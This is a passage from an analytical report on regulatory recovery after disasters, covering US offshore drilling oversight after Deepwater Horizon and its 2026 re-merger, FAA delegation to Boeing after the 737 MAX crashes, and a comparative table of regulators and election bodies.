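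Interior changed the drilling rules more than it changed the organisation. It required more testing of blowout preventers, the equipment that seals a well in an emergency, and independent checks of well designs. It also made companies adopt formal systems for managing safety risks, a requirement the MMS had begun work on in 2006 but had not finished. The Obama administration asked Congress for an extra $66 million for the regulator, raising its original request by 36 percent. If drilling became safer, these changes could explain it as easily as the split could.

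### What the auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, followed the new safety bureau, BSEE, for years. Almost six years after the blowout, GAO's *Oil and Gas Management* (2016) found that BSEE was still investigating accidents under procedures from before the disaster. Those procedures did not require investigators to plan their work or document their evidence properly. BSEE also had no criteria for deciding when to warn a company and when to fine it.

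BSEE reversed one of its own reforms. In 2011 it had made regional environmental staff report to headquarters so that their concerns would get proper weight. In February 2015 it put them back under regional directors, and it did not explain why in its planning documents.

In February 2017 GAO added the restructuring of offshore oversight to its High-Risk List of government operations that it considers especially vulnerable to failure or waste. A month later it published another critical review, *Oil and Gas Management* (2017). BSEE had been trying since 2012 to identify the most dangerous platforms and give them extra inspections. Headquarters hired a national laboratory to build a risk model, but barely consulted the Gulf staff who had done such inspections before. A pilot cast doubt on the model's usefulness, the instructions to inspectors were unclear, and BSEE stopped the pilot.

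BSEE had also tried three times to measure its own performance. It cancelled the contract for the first attempt, lacked the data to use the 12 measures from the second, and repeatedly missed deadlines for reviewing the measures from the third. Officials told Rusco's team that headquarters and the regions distrusted each other, partly because the reorganisation had created a new headquarters whose staff had few relationships with the regions. Australia's prudential regulator had similar difficulties in its first years.

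To get off GAO's High Risk List, an agency must satisfy GAO on five points: committed leaders, enough capacity, a plan, monitoring and demonstrated progress. BSEE wrote the missing investigation and enforcement procedures in 2017 and 2018. It also set up an employee council and an ombudsman, completed a study of the risks of its regional reporting lines, and in 2020 approved five new environmental posts. The trade association Energy Workforce reports in *Offshore Oil and Gas Oversight Removed from GAO High Risk List* (2021) that BSEE's director, Scott Angelle, ran a programme of more than 180 actions, each with a deadline and someone responsible for it. GAO took the restructuring off the list in March 2021.

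GAO cannot order agencies to act, and Interior neither agreed nor disagreed with its recommendations. But GAO named specific gaps, published what BSEE did about each one, and reported to Congress, which could hold hearings. GAO also has its own staff and is outside the executive branch, unlike the Australian authority that assesses financial regulators. BSEE had planned to write the new procedures since 2013, so it might have finished them anyway, but this is doubtful because it often missed deadlines.

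BSEE still had problems with oversight and enforcement after leaving the list. In the same month, GAO's *Offshore Oil and Gas* (2021) found that BSEE lacked a robust process for overseeing about 8,600 miles of active pipelines on the Gulf seabed. In 2024 GAO looked at whether companies were plugging old wells and removing old platforms on time. In a passage quoted in Oil & Gas Journal's *GAO*, it wrote that BSEE's citations and orders were "essentially warnings" and that BSEE rarely imposed fines. BSEE had written procedures for using its penalties by 2018, but six years later it was still not using them much, at least against companies that missed these deadlines. The five points seem better suited to checking how an agency is managed than whether it will confront a powerful company.

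Accident records can't show whether oversight improved. No American offshore spill since 2010 has come close to Deepwater Horizon, but the decades before it had no comparable spill either. Disasters of this size are so rare that 16 years without one prove little. Less than three weeks before the explosion, President Obama remarked that modern oil rigs generally did not cause spills. Inspectors made about 11,980 inspections of oil and gas structures in 2025, when there were nearly 1,300 offshore structures to oversee, but the count does not show what they found or what they did about it.

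### Carrigan's challenge

Salazar and Obama justified the split by saying that the agency's jobs conflicted. *Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan, 2012) tested whether such conflicts generally make regulators perform worse. It compared 144 federal agencies using scores that the White House budget office gave to 1,062 government programmes between 2002 and 2008, based partly on how well the programmes met their goals. According to a Cato Institute review of Carrigan's later book, agencies that combined regulation with another job scored 32 percent lower than other regulators and 17 percent lower than agencies that did no regulating.

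That seems to support the split, but the details fit the usual explanation poorly. Critics of mixed missions generally argue that an agency neglects safety in favour of its other job, whereas Carrigan found that these agencies did about equally badly at both. Staff surveys suggested that confusion over goals explained some of the gap, but not most of it. Comparing different agencies also can't show what would happen if one were divided, because governments may combine jobs precisely where the work is hard to separate. The scores are also imperfect, since White House officials were grading their own government's programmes.

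Carrigan's account of the MMS also casts doubt on the official explanation. The revenue staff worked mainly in Colorado, far from the engineers and inspectors on the Gulf coast, and the two groups had so little contact that they struggled to share data. Collecting royalties therefore seems unlikely to have corrupted safety inspectors. Leasing and safety staff did work closely together, so those two jobs could have conflicted. But Carrigan thinks the agency favoured drilling mainly because politicians and the public wanted it to.

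The evidence for this is fairly strong. Every relevant law Congress passed between 1995 and 2009 was mainly about encouraging offshore drilling or collecting more revenue. MMS officials testified at 41 non-budget hearings between 1996 and 2009, and only one dealt substantially with regulation. In March 2010 Gallup found that Americans favored energy production over environmental protection by seven percentage points. During the spill they favored the environment by 16 points, but by March 2011 they favored production again, by nine.

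Carrigan thinks combining jobs in one agency can be better when the work overlaps heavily, even if the goals conflict. For example, if a survey finds high-pressure gas beneath a block of seabed, leasing staff need to know because it affects the block's value, and safety staff need to know because it could cause a blowout. In a single agency, one geologist can tell both groups, while two agencies need a reliable way to share the survey. An agency can reduce the conflict by keeping its groups apart, as the MMS did with revenue, but it then loses some of the benefit of combining them.

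Carrigan also sees an advantage in how little the split changed. Public opinion can shift sharply after a disaster and then shift back, and a mostly symbolic reform leaves the government free to make a better-considered change later. This argument gives too much weight to opinion in quiet years. People who have not seen a major spill for decades may underestimate the danger, and a safety regulator is useful partly because it keeps paying attention after the public has stopped.

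### The case for keeping them apart

The presidential commission on the spill concluded in 2011 that combining leasing and safety had caused "internal tensions and a confusion of goals" and left the MMS more open to outside pressure. Norway and Britain had separated the two jobs well before the United States did.

Carrigan's explanation can also support the split. If the pressure to drill comes from Congress and the White House, a safety bureau with its own director and budget can resist it more easily than a division of an agency that must also meet leasing targets. A dispute between two bureaus is also easier for outsiders to notice than one that a single director settles in private. Adair Turner made a similar argument for separating prudential and conduct supervision in Britain.

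BSEE was only a partial test of the argument for giving a regulator a single job, because it stayed in the same department as BOEM and under the same assistant secretary. The statistics point to better results from single-job regulators on average, but the evidence on the MMS suggests that dividing it was unlikely to do much good while the political pressure remained.

### The merger of 2026

The Department of the Interior announced in April 2026 that it would recombine BOEM and BSEE. On 10 July Doug Burgum, the interior secretary, signed the order creating the Marine Minerals Administration (Department of the Interior, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*). The revenue office stays separate, which the department says will avoid conflicts of interest over money.

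Interior gave two main reasons for merging the bureaus: they had duplicate managers, computer systems and support staff, even though many of their employees already worked in the same places, and a single agency could better advance President Trump's plans for more offshore energy and mining. Interior also addressed the original reason for the split, arguing that reviews of Deepwater Horizon had mainly blamed the companies, not the organisation of the MMS. The companies did cause the blowout, but a safety regulator is supposed to catch such failures, and the presidential commission had criticised the way the MMS combined its jobs.

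The argument about duplication is better, since the bureaus never fully separated. But if they already share offices and systems, merging them may save less than Interior hopes.

The administration also wants to cut the two bureaus' combined staff by 20 percent. A House spending bill would cut BOEM's funding by 20 percent and BSEE's by 11 percent, according to Northey and Stevenson (2026) in *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*, an article reposted by Rep. Jared Huffman's office. Burgum told Congress that he wanted "more inspectors" and would find savings by centralising support staff. He may be able to do both, but the agency is also taking on seabed mining. Six days after Burgum signed the order, it published a proposed notice for its first sale of mineral leases (Schuler, 2026, *Trump Administration Advances First Offshore Critical Minerals Lease Sale*).

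Huffman and three other Democrats asked GAO to investigate whether the merger would remove the "firewall" between development and safety. The presidential commission's lead investigator called the plan "exceedingly reckless". Walter Cruickshank, a former offshore regulator with long experience, was less worried and thought that a well-designed agency could still focus on safety. The effect on safety therefore depends largely on details that Interior had not settled when Burgum signed the order. The new director has nine months to finalise the structure, including who has authority over safety enforcement.

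### Orders, rules and laws

The split and the merger rested on the same legal power. *Reorganization Plan No. 3 of 1950* gives the secretary nearly all the functions of Interior's agencies, and lets the secretary delegate them and move staff, property and money around the department. Salazar could therefore divide the MMS, and Burgum could recombine leasing and safety, without a vote in Congress. Senator Jeff Merkley accused Burgum of ignoring a duty to notify Congress in advance, which is an objection to how Burgum used the power rather than to the power itself.

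Congress could have made the split harder to undo by writing it into law. Most of the reorganisation bills introduced after the spill would have done so in some form, and the House passed one in July 2010, but none was enacted. Congress held 13 hearings on offshore regulation that year and only three in 2012. The split still lasted almost 15 years. The first Trump administration considered a merger but did not carry it out, which shows that an order can last a long time if nobody in power is determined to reverse it.

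The safety rules are harder to undo than the split because changing them normally requires a published proposal and a period for public comment. In October 2010, a court threw out one of Interior's first safety directives because the department had skipped that process. By then, Interior had already issued a formal rule with much of the same content. The merger order left the existing rules in force, and Interior promised "No Regulatory Rollbacks" during the transition. But *Trump Administration Proposes Rolling Back Obama-Era Arctic Drilling Rules* (Schuler, 2026) reports that on 3 August 2026 the department proposed loosening the rules for exploratory drilling in the Arctic. Opponents can at least comment on that proposal and challenge the final rule in court.

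A law would have protected the split better, because Burgum would have needed majorities in both houses of Congress to repeal it. But it would not have guaranteed an effective safety bureau. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau exists by law, and its acting director still stopped most of its work.

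## The US aviation regulator after the Boeing 737 MAX crashes

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an airliner's design before the aircraft can carry passengers in the United States. Unlike the Minerals Management Service, which sent its own inspectors to the rigs, the FAA leaves much of the checking to the manufacturer's employees. Letting a regulated firm or its staff carry out checks on the regulator's behalf is called delegation. In October 2018 and March 2019, two almost new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killing 346 people. The same flight-control software contributed to both crashes, and the FAA had approved the aircraft without fully understanding that software.

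### Why Boeing employees act for the FAA

The FAA certifies an airliner's design once, and each finished aircraft then needs an airworthiness certificate before delivery. Federal law lets the FAA delegate work on both. Since 2009, Boeing has paid and managed a unit of its own employees who check the company's work against the rules and sign on the FAA's behalf. Under the older system, the FAA appointed such people individually and its own engineers supervised them.

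Delegation is attractive mainly because the FAA has so few engineers. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, reports that Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people and the FAA office overseeing it had 45. Only 24 of the 45 were engineers, and some of those may have been beginners. They had to supervise the Boeing unit and approve the work the FAA had not delegated. Congress wanted even more delegation and passed a law to encourage it, which took effect 24 days before the first crash.

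### How the flight-control software won approval

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and their position tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing countered this with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Boeing first designed MCAS for steep turns at high speed. When flight tests showed poor handling near a stall at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to those conditions and raised the limit on each stabiliser movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The extended version relied on a single sensor.

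Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to a malfunction within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second, or about 1.1 degrees in four seconds, which a pilot could easily correct. But a full 2.5-degree movement took just over nine seconds, and in a 2012 simulator test a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and called the result "catastrophic". MCAS could also activate again after the pilots had corrected it, and on the Indonesian flight it did so more than 20 times.

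Few people at the FAA could have put these facts together. The agency initially delegated about 40 percent of the aircraft's certification plans to Boeing, and more as work went on. It kept the safety documents on MCAS at first, then handed those over too. By 2016 Boeing's unit was handling 87 percent of the certification work, according to an inspector general's figure in Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. When Boeing extended MCAS, it did not update some of the documents, and it scattered the description across several others. The FAA's test pilots knew about the late change, but The Columbian reports that the agency's safety engineers did not. Some FAA engineers did not have complete information about MCAS until after the Indonesian crash (Insurance Journal, 2020).

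Boeing also played MCAS down. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) quotes minutes from 2013 warning that presenting MCAS as a new function could bring "a greater certification and training impact". One of the employees authorised to act for the FAA agreed to describe it as part of an older system. The committee found no evidence that any of the four such employees who knew about the ten-second test told the FAA. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA officials who decide on pilot training, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge. (A jury later acquitted the only pilot whom prosecutors charged.)

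The international reviewers believed that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. Nobody can test that, but it is plausible, because safety engineers look for weaknesses like a powerful system's dependence on one sensor.

### Pressure on staff and the charge of capture

The House committee's report blamed the crashes partly on "regulatory capture". In a 2016 Boeing survey of its employees who acted for the FAA, 39 percent of respondents perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. FAA managers had also overruled their own specialists on lightning protection for the Boeing 787.

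Democratic staff wrote that report, but a Senate Commerce Committee investigation ordered by the committee's Republican chairman was also harsh. The committee concluded that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reactions even while the agency was reviewing the redesigned aircraft.

The approval of MCAS still fits Carpenter and Moss's strict test poorly. The DOT Office of Inspector General, which audits the transport department and its agencies, found in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. An agency that doesn't know what a system does can approve it without wanting to please the manufacturer. The FAA's conduct after the first crash is harder to excuse. In December 2018 the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. It had already told pilots how to respond to a malfunction,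 and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

### The 2020 law

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which still let the FAA delegate approvals to manufacturers but changed the terms. A manufacturer must now tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's path or speed without a command from the pilots, and about any later changes to that system. The FAA must check the assumptions about how pilots will react to a critical feature before it delegates approval of that feature. Since 2022 it has also had to approve each new member of the manufacturer's unit that handles delegated approvals, and it can fine managers who interfere with the unit's work.

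The act also required an outside panel to examine companies' units. The panel reported in February 2024, and the FAA accepted all 53 of its recommendations, according to the FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024). Forty-four were for Boeing alone and seven for the FAA alone. The panel found that Boeing's reorganisation of its unit had made interference harder, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and layoffs. The law can punish a manager who threatens an employee, but it is less useful when a manager retaliates by giving a smaller pay rise.

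Some of the reforms have moved slowly or been weakened. The act barred the FAA from approving airliners without a modern crew-alerting system after December 2022. When two new versions of the MAX were about to miss the deadline, Congress exempted them in return for other safety improvements. In June 2026, two of the inspector general's 14 recommendations from 2021 were still open. One was to update the rule on new versions of old designs, which had let Boeing certify parts of the MAX to 1967 standards.

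### Other countries stop relying on the FAA

Aviation regulators normally trust one another. The country where a company designs an aircraft does most of the certification, and other countries accept its work after a limited review. When an aircraft proves dangerous, they usually wait for that country to act. But in March 2019, China grounded the MAX the day after the Ethiopian crash, the European Union and others followed, and the FAA acted only after Canada had.

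The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) then set four conditions for letting the aircraft return to service. EASA had to approve Boeing's changes itself instead of relying on the FAA, and carry out its own, broader review of the design. Investigators had to understand both crashes sufficiently, and pilots had to be properly trained. China set similar conditions on design changes, training and the crash findings.

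The FAA cleared the MAX in November 2020, after Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors and activate only once per event. Fortune (2020) reported that EASA was satisfied with the work and ready to lift its ban soon. EASA and Canada both cleared the aircraft in January 2021, but they went further than the FAA. They let crews switch off a stall warning that a faulty sensor could set off, because the warning had added to the confusion in the cockpit. EASA also temporarily barred autopilot use on some precision approaches. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with the MAX until January 2023.

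Rivalry may have influenced some of this, since Airbus is European and China was in a trade dispute with the United States. But the European and Canadian demands were specific and technical, and they gave the FAA a reason to do careful work. A foreign aviation regulator can keep an aircraft out of its airspace, whereas the foreign experts who reviewed Japan's nuclear regulator could only offer advice. Boeing sells most of its airliners abroad, so FAA approval is worth much less to the company if other countries won't accept it.

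### The door plug

On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew off a nearly new Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. The aircraft landed safely and nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent agency that investigates transport accidents, soon found that workers at Boeing's factory in Renton had left out the bolts that held the panel in place, as KGW reported. In its final report in 2025, the NTSB blamed Boeing's training and supervision, and named ineffective FAA oversight as a contributing factor.

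Japan and Australia had to set up an outside inquiry after each disaster, but American aviation has a permanent outside investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Congress took it out of the transport department in 1974 so that it could criticise the FAA without reporting to the same department. The NTSB cannot order the FAA or Boeing to do anything, but it publishes its evidence and recommendations, which makes them hard to ignore.

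The door plug failure tested the FAA's decision to take delegated work back from Boeing. It did not directly test the new rules on certifying designs, because the missing bolts were a production fault, while the failure over MCAS concerned design. The agency had stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019, and in 2020 it promised to inspect each new aircraft in person (FAA), so the Alaska aircraft left the factory with a government certificate. An inspector at the end of the line can't see bolts behind a finished cabin wall, and Boeing had no record of the work on the panel, though a record might have prompted a closer look.

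The FAA responded by grounding 171 aircraft within a day, stopping Boeing from expanding MAX production, demanding a quality improvement plan and sending more inspectors to Renton, according to its *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft*. Boeing failed 33 of 89 production checks in a six-week audit. Mike Whitaker, then head of the FAA, admitted that the agency had been "too hands off" and had concentrated on paperwork.

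That October, the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) still judged those processes ineffective. The FAA was completing more audits than required, but they were not thorough enough to find important faults. The agency had also failed to show how it would resolve complaints of pressure on Boeing employees who acted on the FAA's behalf, according to the Anchorage Daily News (2024). Five years after the crashes, the FAA was willing to confront Boeing once something had gone wrong, but it was still poor at finding problems before then.

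### Easing the cap and returning the checks

The production cap was a much stronger sanction than the fines. The FAA held Boeing to 38 MAX aircraft a month, and Boeing could build more only by satisfying the agency that its production was stable. The FAA also sought $3.1 million in fines for violations between September 2023 and February 2024, including violations related to the door plug (Fortune, 2025). Boeing's 2024 revenue was about $66.5 billion, so the fines equaled less than half an hour of sales. *Boeing's $3.1 Million FAA Fine Payment Went Undisclosed* (Ryan, 2026) reports that Boeing has since paid them.

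In one of those cases, the FAA alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a member of the company's unit to sign off an aircraft so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule, even though the member had found that the aircraft did not comply with the standards. The 2020 law had not ended such pressure, but the FAA now at least detected and penalised a case of it.

The FAA raised the production cap to 42 aircraft a month in October 2025 and to 47 in May 2026. Boeing has struggled to sustain that rate because its wing production lagged, according to Airways Magazine's *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX*. Boeing hopes to reach 52 a month in 2027 (CAPA's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027*).

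The agency also returned the final checks to Boeing in stages. From September 2025, Boeing and FAA inspectors alternated weeks issuing airworthiness certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft. The FAA compared the two groups' findings over eight months and found them similar, so since 20 July 2026 Boeing has been able to issue certificates for all MAX and 787 aircraft (FAA, 2026). The FAA says its inspectors can now spend more time looking for faults earlier in production, which makes sense after the door plug blowout.

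Having Boeing's staff and the FAA's inspect in alternating weeks was a sensible trial, and few regulators test a change this carefully before making it. But the result shows only that the two groups found about the same things. Their findings would still match if neither could see a missing bolt behind a wall. Boeing also knew that the FAA was comparing results, so the trial can't show how Boeing's staff will behave after several years without a comparison.

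The FAA's oversight faces further tests. In November 2026 a new MAX production line cleared a regulatory hurdle, but Boeing must complete an FAA audit before delivering aircraft from it (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026, *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*). The same month the inspector general opened another audit of how the FAA oversees manufacturers and their suppliers (Focal News, 2026, *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit*). The FAA has also had trouble keeping its leaders. Its head has a five-year term, but Whitaker left after 15 months and his predecessor after less than three years.

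### Could the FAA do without delegation?

In March 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators that ending delegation would take roughly 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. He was defending his agency's system, so the estimate may be high. Even if it was accurate, the money alone would not rule out ending delegation, because American airlines carried more than 900 million passengers that year and the cost would have been about $2 per passenger.

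Finding qualified staff would be harder. Most of the engineers who understand a new flight-control system are designing it, and those who left to work for the government would gradually lose touch with the latest designs. A regulator that took back all the work could therefore end up with independent but shallow checks. AI companies that test their own models have a similar advantage in expertise over outside testers.

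Delegation also has a good safety record. When the international reviewers reported in 2019, American airlines had lost only one passenger in an accident in more than ten years. The reviewers thought that even extensive delegation was safe if the regulator stayed closely involved. But the American figure leaves out both MAX crashes, which happened abroad, and it also reflects better engines, pilot training and air traffic control. Almost every aviation regulator delegates, so there is no comparable regulator to show what would happen without delegation.

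The regulator should focus on which decisions to keep. Some foreign regulators publish criteria for this, such as how critical a feature is, how new it is, and how well similar features have worked before. The reviewers thought MCAS should have qualified as new because it differed in important ways from the version on an earlier Boeing military tanker. To apply such criteria, the FAA needs enough experienced engineers to recognise what is new, and those engineers need to hear from the people doing the checks. Boeing's procedures made this communication difficult, because members of its unit had to try to settle problems internally first and give the unit a summary of any technical conversation with the FAA. The FAA's 24 engineers could not have repeated the work of the unit's 1,500 people, but a few of them could have studied MCAS closely if someone had told them how much it had changed.

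## Which design features went with recovery

The FAA had too few engineers who could recognise a risky design. Some other oversight bodies had the experts but lacked legal powers, and others had both but lost their political protection. The table compares sixteen bodies, or periods in a body's history, on eight features that reformers often rely on and on the four measures of recovery.

An outside inquiry is marked "yes" if it could compel evidence. "Broad appointment" means that political rivals share in choosing the leaders. "Public evidence" means that outsiders can check important decisions against the original data. For election bodies, "apart from promotion" means separate from the government of the day. A question mark means unknown or not yet tested.

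| Body | Outside inquiry | Statute | Broad appointment | Secure funding | Apart from promotion | Own expertise | Public evidence | Recurring review | Conduct | Results | Trust | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK bank soundness (PRA) | partly | yes | no | yes | partly | yes | no | ? | partly | ? | ? | partly |
| UK financial conduct (FCA) | partly | yes | no | yes | partly | partly | partly | ? | partly | no | no | partly |
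| Australia, soundness (APRA), after 2001 | yes | yes | no | partly | yes | yes | no | partly | partly | partly | ? | partly |
| Australia, conduct (ASIC), after 2019 | yes | yes | no | partly | yes | ? | partly | partly | partly | no | ? | ? |
| US Federal Reserve supervision, after 2008 | partly | yes | no | yes | yes | partly | partly | ? | no | no | ? | partly |
| US consumer finance (CFPB) | partly | yes | no | partly | yes | yes | ? | ? | partly | ? | partly | no |
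| US drugs (FDA), after 2007 | partly | yes | no | partly | yes | partly | partly | partly | partly | partly | ? | partly |
| French drugs (ANSM) | partly | yes | no | ? | yes | partly | partly | partly | partly | partly | no | ? |
| Mexico's IFE, 1996–2003 | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | partly | partly | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Mexico's IFE, 2003–2007 | no | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | partly | partly | ? | yes | no | no |
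| Mexico's INE, from 2014 | no | yes | partly | no | partly | yes | partly | partly | partly | yes | partly | partly |
| Kenya's commissions, 2009–2017 | yes | yes | ? | ? | yes | partly | no | partly | no | no | no | no |
| Kenya's IEBC, 2022 election | yes | yes | ? | ? | yes | partly | yes | partly | partly | yes | partly | no |
| Japan's nuclear regulator (NRA) | yes | yes | partly | ? | yes | partly | partly | yes | yes | partly | ? | partly |
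| US offshore safety (BSEE) | partly | no | no | no | partly | partly | partly | yes | no | ? | ? | no |
| US aviation (FAA), after 2020 | yes | yes | no | no | partly | partly | partly | yes | partly | no | ? | partly |

These entries are judgements, and a fair-minded reader could move many of them by one step, but some patterns would remain. None of the sixteen has a clear "yes" for durability. Trust is unknown for half of them, mostly because nobody surveyed the public about the regulator before and after the reform. Fifteen of the sixteen rest on a statute, including several that did badly, so having a statute can't explain why some did better than others.

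Mexico's election institute between 1996 and 2003 is the only body with a "yes" for conduct, results and trust, and the only one with fully broad appointment. Broad appointment may have helped, but the institute also had a protected budget and a career service, and we can't separate the effects of these features using the table. Pairs of similar cases that differ in one important respect are more informative.

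### A statute or an order

Japan and the United States both separated safety regulation from industry promotion after a disaster. Japan did it for nuclear power by law, and its regulator is still a separate body. The United States did it for offshore drilling by order, and a later order has undone most of that separation. But the two cases also differed in many other ways. The Fukushima evacuations gave Japanese opponents of nuclear power a lasting cause, and Japan moved its regulator to a different ministry, while the two American bureaus stayed in one department.

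A comparison within the United States removes some of these differences. The safety powers that Congress gave the FDA in 2007 remained in force under the administration that merged the offshore bureaus. But that administration wanted more drilling and had no similarly strong reason to repeal the FDA's powers.

We can safely infer only that a statute protects a body's existence better than an order does. The case of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau shows that a statute protects a body's daily work much less than its existence.

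### Who chooses the members

Mexico's two election councils are a closer comparison, because the same law, two-thirds rule and career service applied to both. Every party in the lower house joined the 1996 agreement on the first council, but the left-wing PRD dropped out of the 2003 talks on the second. Losing parties accepted the national results under the first council in 1997, 2000 and 2003, while the PRD rejected the 2006 result under the second.

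Estévez and colleagues argue that an election body needs party leaders' confidence more than voters', because leaders decide whether to concede and their supporters tend to follow. But the 2006 race was also extremely close, and the government had tried to prosecute the losing candidate. The two cases moderately support the claim that excluding a party gives it a reason to reject defeat, and more weakly support the claim that including a party will make it accept defeat.

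Party involvement has drawbacks too. Estévez and colleagues warn that councillors may court parties that can offer them jobs later. They found that the Mexican parties that had demanded impartiality most loudly were the ones that tended to advance their nominees' careers. Nascimento (2026) compared 157 national elections in *Do Formal rules matter?* and found that experts rated elections about 4.7 points lower, on a 100-point scale, where parties had formal powers to supervise the election body. Countries may grant those powers because the parties already distrust one another, so the powers may not have caused the lower ratings. Supervising a body is also different from helping to choose its members.

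### Published and withheld records

The Kenyan elections of 2017 and 2022 are the best-matched pair of cases. They had the same commission chairman, the same legal duty to publish polling-station results and the same losing candidate, Raila Odinga. The commission withheld records in 2017 but put nearly all the result forms online in 2022. The Supreme Court annulled the first result and upheld the second, although the much smaller margin in 2022 should have made that result harder to defend.

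Judges and journalists compared particular forms with particular totals, which is strong evidence that publishing the forms let outsiders check the count. The evidence that publication produced trust is weak, since Odinga still rejected the outcome. The court also deserves some credit, because its 2017 ruling showed the commission what would happen if it withheld its records again.

The records need to include the evidence required to check a company's claims. Japan's nuclear regulator streamed its meetings, but it still missed Chubu Electric's false earthquake estimate because neither the regulator nor the public had the simulations that the company had discarded.

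### Replacing a body or reforming it

Whether a government replaced the agency or kept it seemed to matter little for the French and American drug regulators, and the other cases don't favour either approach. Japan's nuclear regulator is the strongest evidence for replacement, but it also started work with almost every reactor shut and the authority to keep them shut. Australia's APRA is the strongest evidence for reforming an existing agency, although an export boom helped it through its main test.

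The comparison may also understate the benefits of replacement, because governments tend to abolish the bodies that failed worst. But reorganisation can also cause problems. APRA lost experienced staff when it was new, headquarters and regional staff at the American offshore regulator distrusted each other for years, and Kenya has twice had to prepare for an election with recently appointed commissioners. The cases support only the weak conclusion that replacement is neither necessary nor sufficient for recovery.

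### Independence across many elections

Studies of elections have much larger samples. Birch and Van Ham (2017), in *Getting away with foul play?*, examined 1,047 national elections held between 1990 and 2012, which experts had rated for problems such as vote buying, intimidation and ballot stuffing. About two-thirds of the countries had a legally independent election commission, but legal independence had no significant effect on the quality of elections. Independence in practice had a large effect, with quality rising by 1.3 points on a scale from 0 to 4 between the least and most independent commissions.

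Legal independence may look useless partly because countries often adopt it in response to fraud. Klassen found that independent commissions often went with lower public ratings of fairness, and offers the related explanation that many of these commissions operate under authoritarian governments.

Other institutions can partly make up for a weak commission. In the study by Birch and Van Ham, independent courts, free media and free civil society groups helped most where the government controlled the commission. The courts' effect faded once a commission was moderately independent, while the media's lasted until the commission was almost fully independent. Partly free media still helped significantly, but partly independent courts did not. In The Gambia in 2005, for example, the commission, which the government controlled in practice, planned to let people vote in by-elections even if they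 were missing from the main register. The High Court stopped this the day before the vote.

Experts rated both the commissions and the elections, which weakens these results because an expert with a good impression of a country may rate both highly. It is also hard to separate the effect of an independent commission from that of a healthy democracy. Nascimento reports that actual independence strongly predicts election quality, but the figures in the text don't match the results table, whose row labels appear to be shifted by one line. With the labels corrected, actual independence has no significant effect once the analysis accounts for the general level of democracy.

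Hanretty and Koop concluded that legal independence is an important influence on regulators' actual independence, though not the only one. Legal protections can therefore be useful despite the findings of the election studies, but a government should not expect much from them alone.

### Starting a recovery and keeping it going

Some features seem to matter most early in a recovery. A failed body usually controls the records of its own failure, so an inquiry that can compel evidence may be the only way to find out what happened, as it probably was in Japan after Fukushima. New powers can also strengthen a body's position quickly, as when Japan made power companies prove that their reactors met new standards before restarting them. A new leader can act before any law passes. The old French drug agency, for example, became bolder under a new director within months of the Mediator scandal.

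None of these features is always necessary. Mexico never held a full inquiry into its 1988 election, and its government destroyed the ballots, but the country still built a trusted election authority within twelve years.

Other features matter more once the scandal has faded. Permanent expert staff preserve knowledge when leaders change, and staggered terms make it harder to replace all the leaders at once. *Structuring Regulators* (Carrigan and Poole, 2015), a review of research on how governments organise regulators, reports that agencies led by career officials tend to perform better than those led by political appointees, though appointees follow elected politicians' wishes more closely. Many of the scholars it covers consider independent funding more important than protecting leaders from removal, because a legislature that controls the budget can still control the agency. Some fear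 that fees from industry invite capture, but Carrigan and Poole found little evidence either way.

Routines that force a decision also help, such as the Australian rating system that ties a bank's poor score to action. Recurring outside review can have a similar effect on the oversight body as a whole if the reviewer names specific gaps and returns to check on them, as Congress's auditor did with the offshore regulator.

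Several popular reforms proved weak on their own:

- A new name. France's new drug agency kept most of the old one's staff and legal liabilities, and soon faced scandals of its own.
- Protection from removal. The Supreme Court struck it down for the head of the American consumer bureau, and in Kenya it could not have filled empty seats.
- A single mission. Britain's conduct regulator had a narrower job than its predecessor and still ignored warnings at the edge of its remit.
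- Review by invited foreign peers. A mission judged Japan's nuclear regulator effectively independent four years before Fukushima.
- Disclosure of interests. French auditors found incomplete declarations that hardly anyone checked.
- More contact with firms. British supervisors held 511 meetings with RBS before it failed.

Most of these could still be useful as part of a larger reform.

### How insiders and the public judge a regulator

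Experiments can test what earns trust in a way that case histories can't. In *What drives trust in regulatory agencies?*, Kappler, Verhoest and colleagues surveyed 752 decision-makers in six European countries, including politicians, officials, company managers and interest groups. Each read about a fictional energy regulator that an independent committee had criticised for its recruitment, procurement and rigid decisions. When the committee looked again a few years later, it found improvement in half of the stories and none in the other half.

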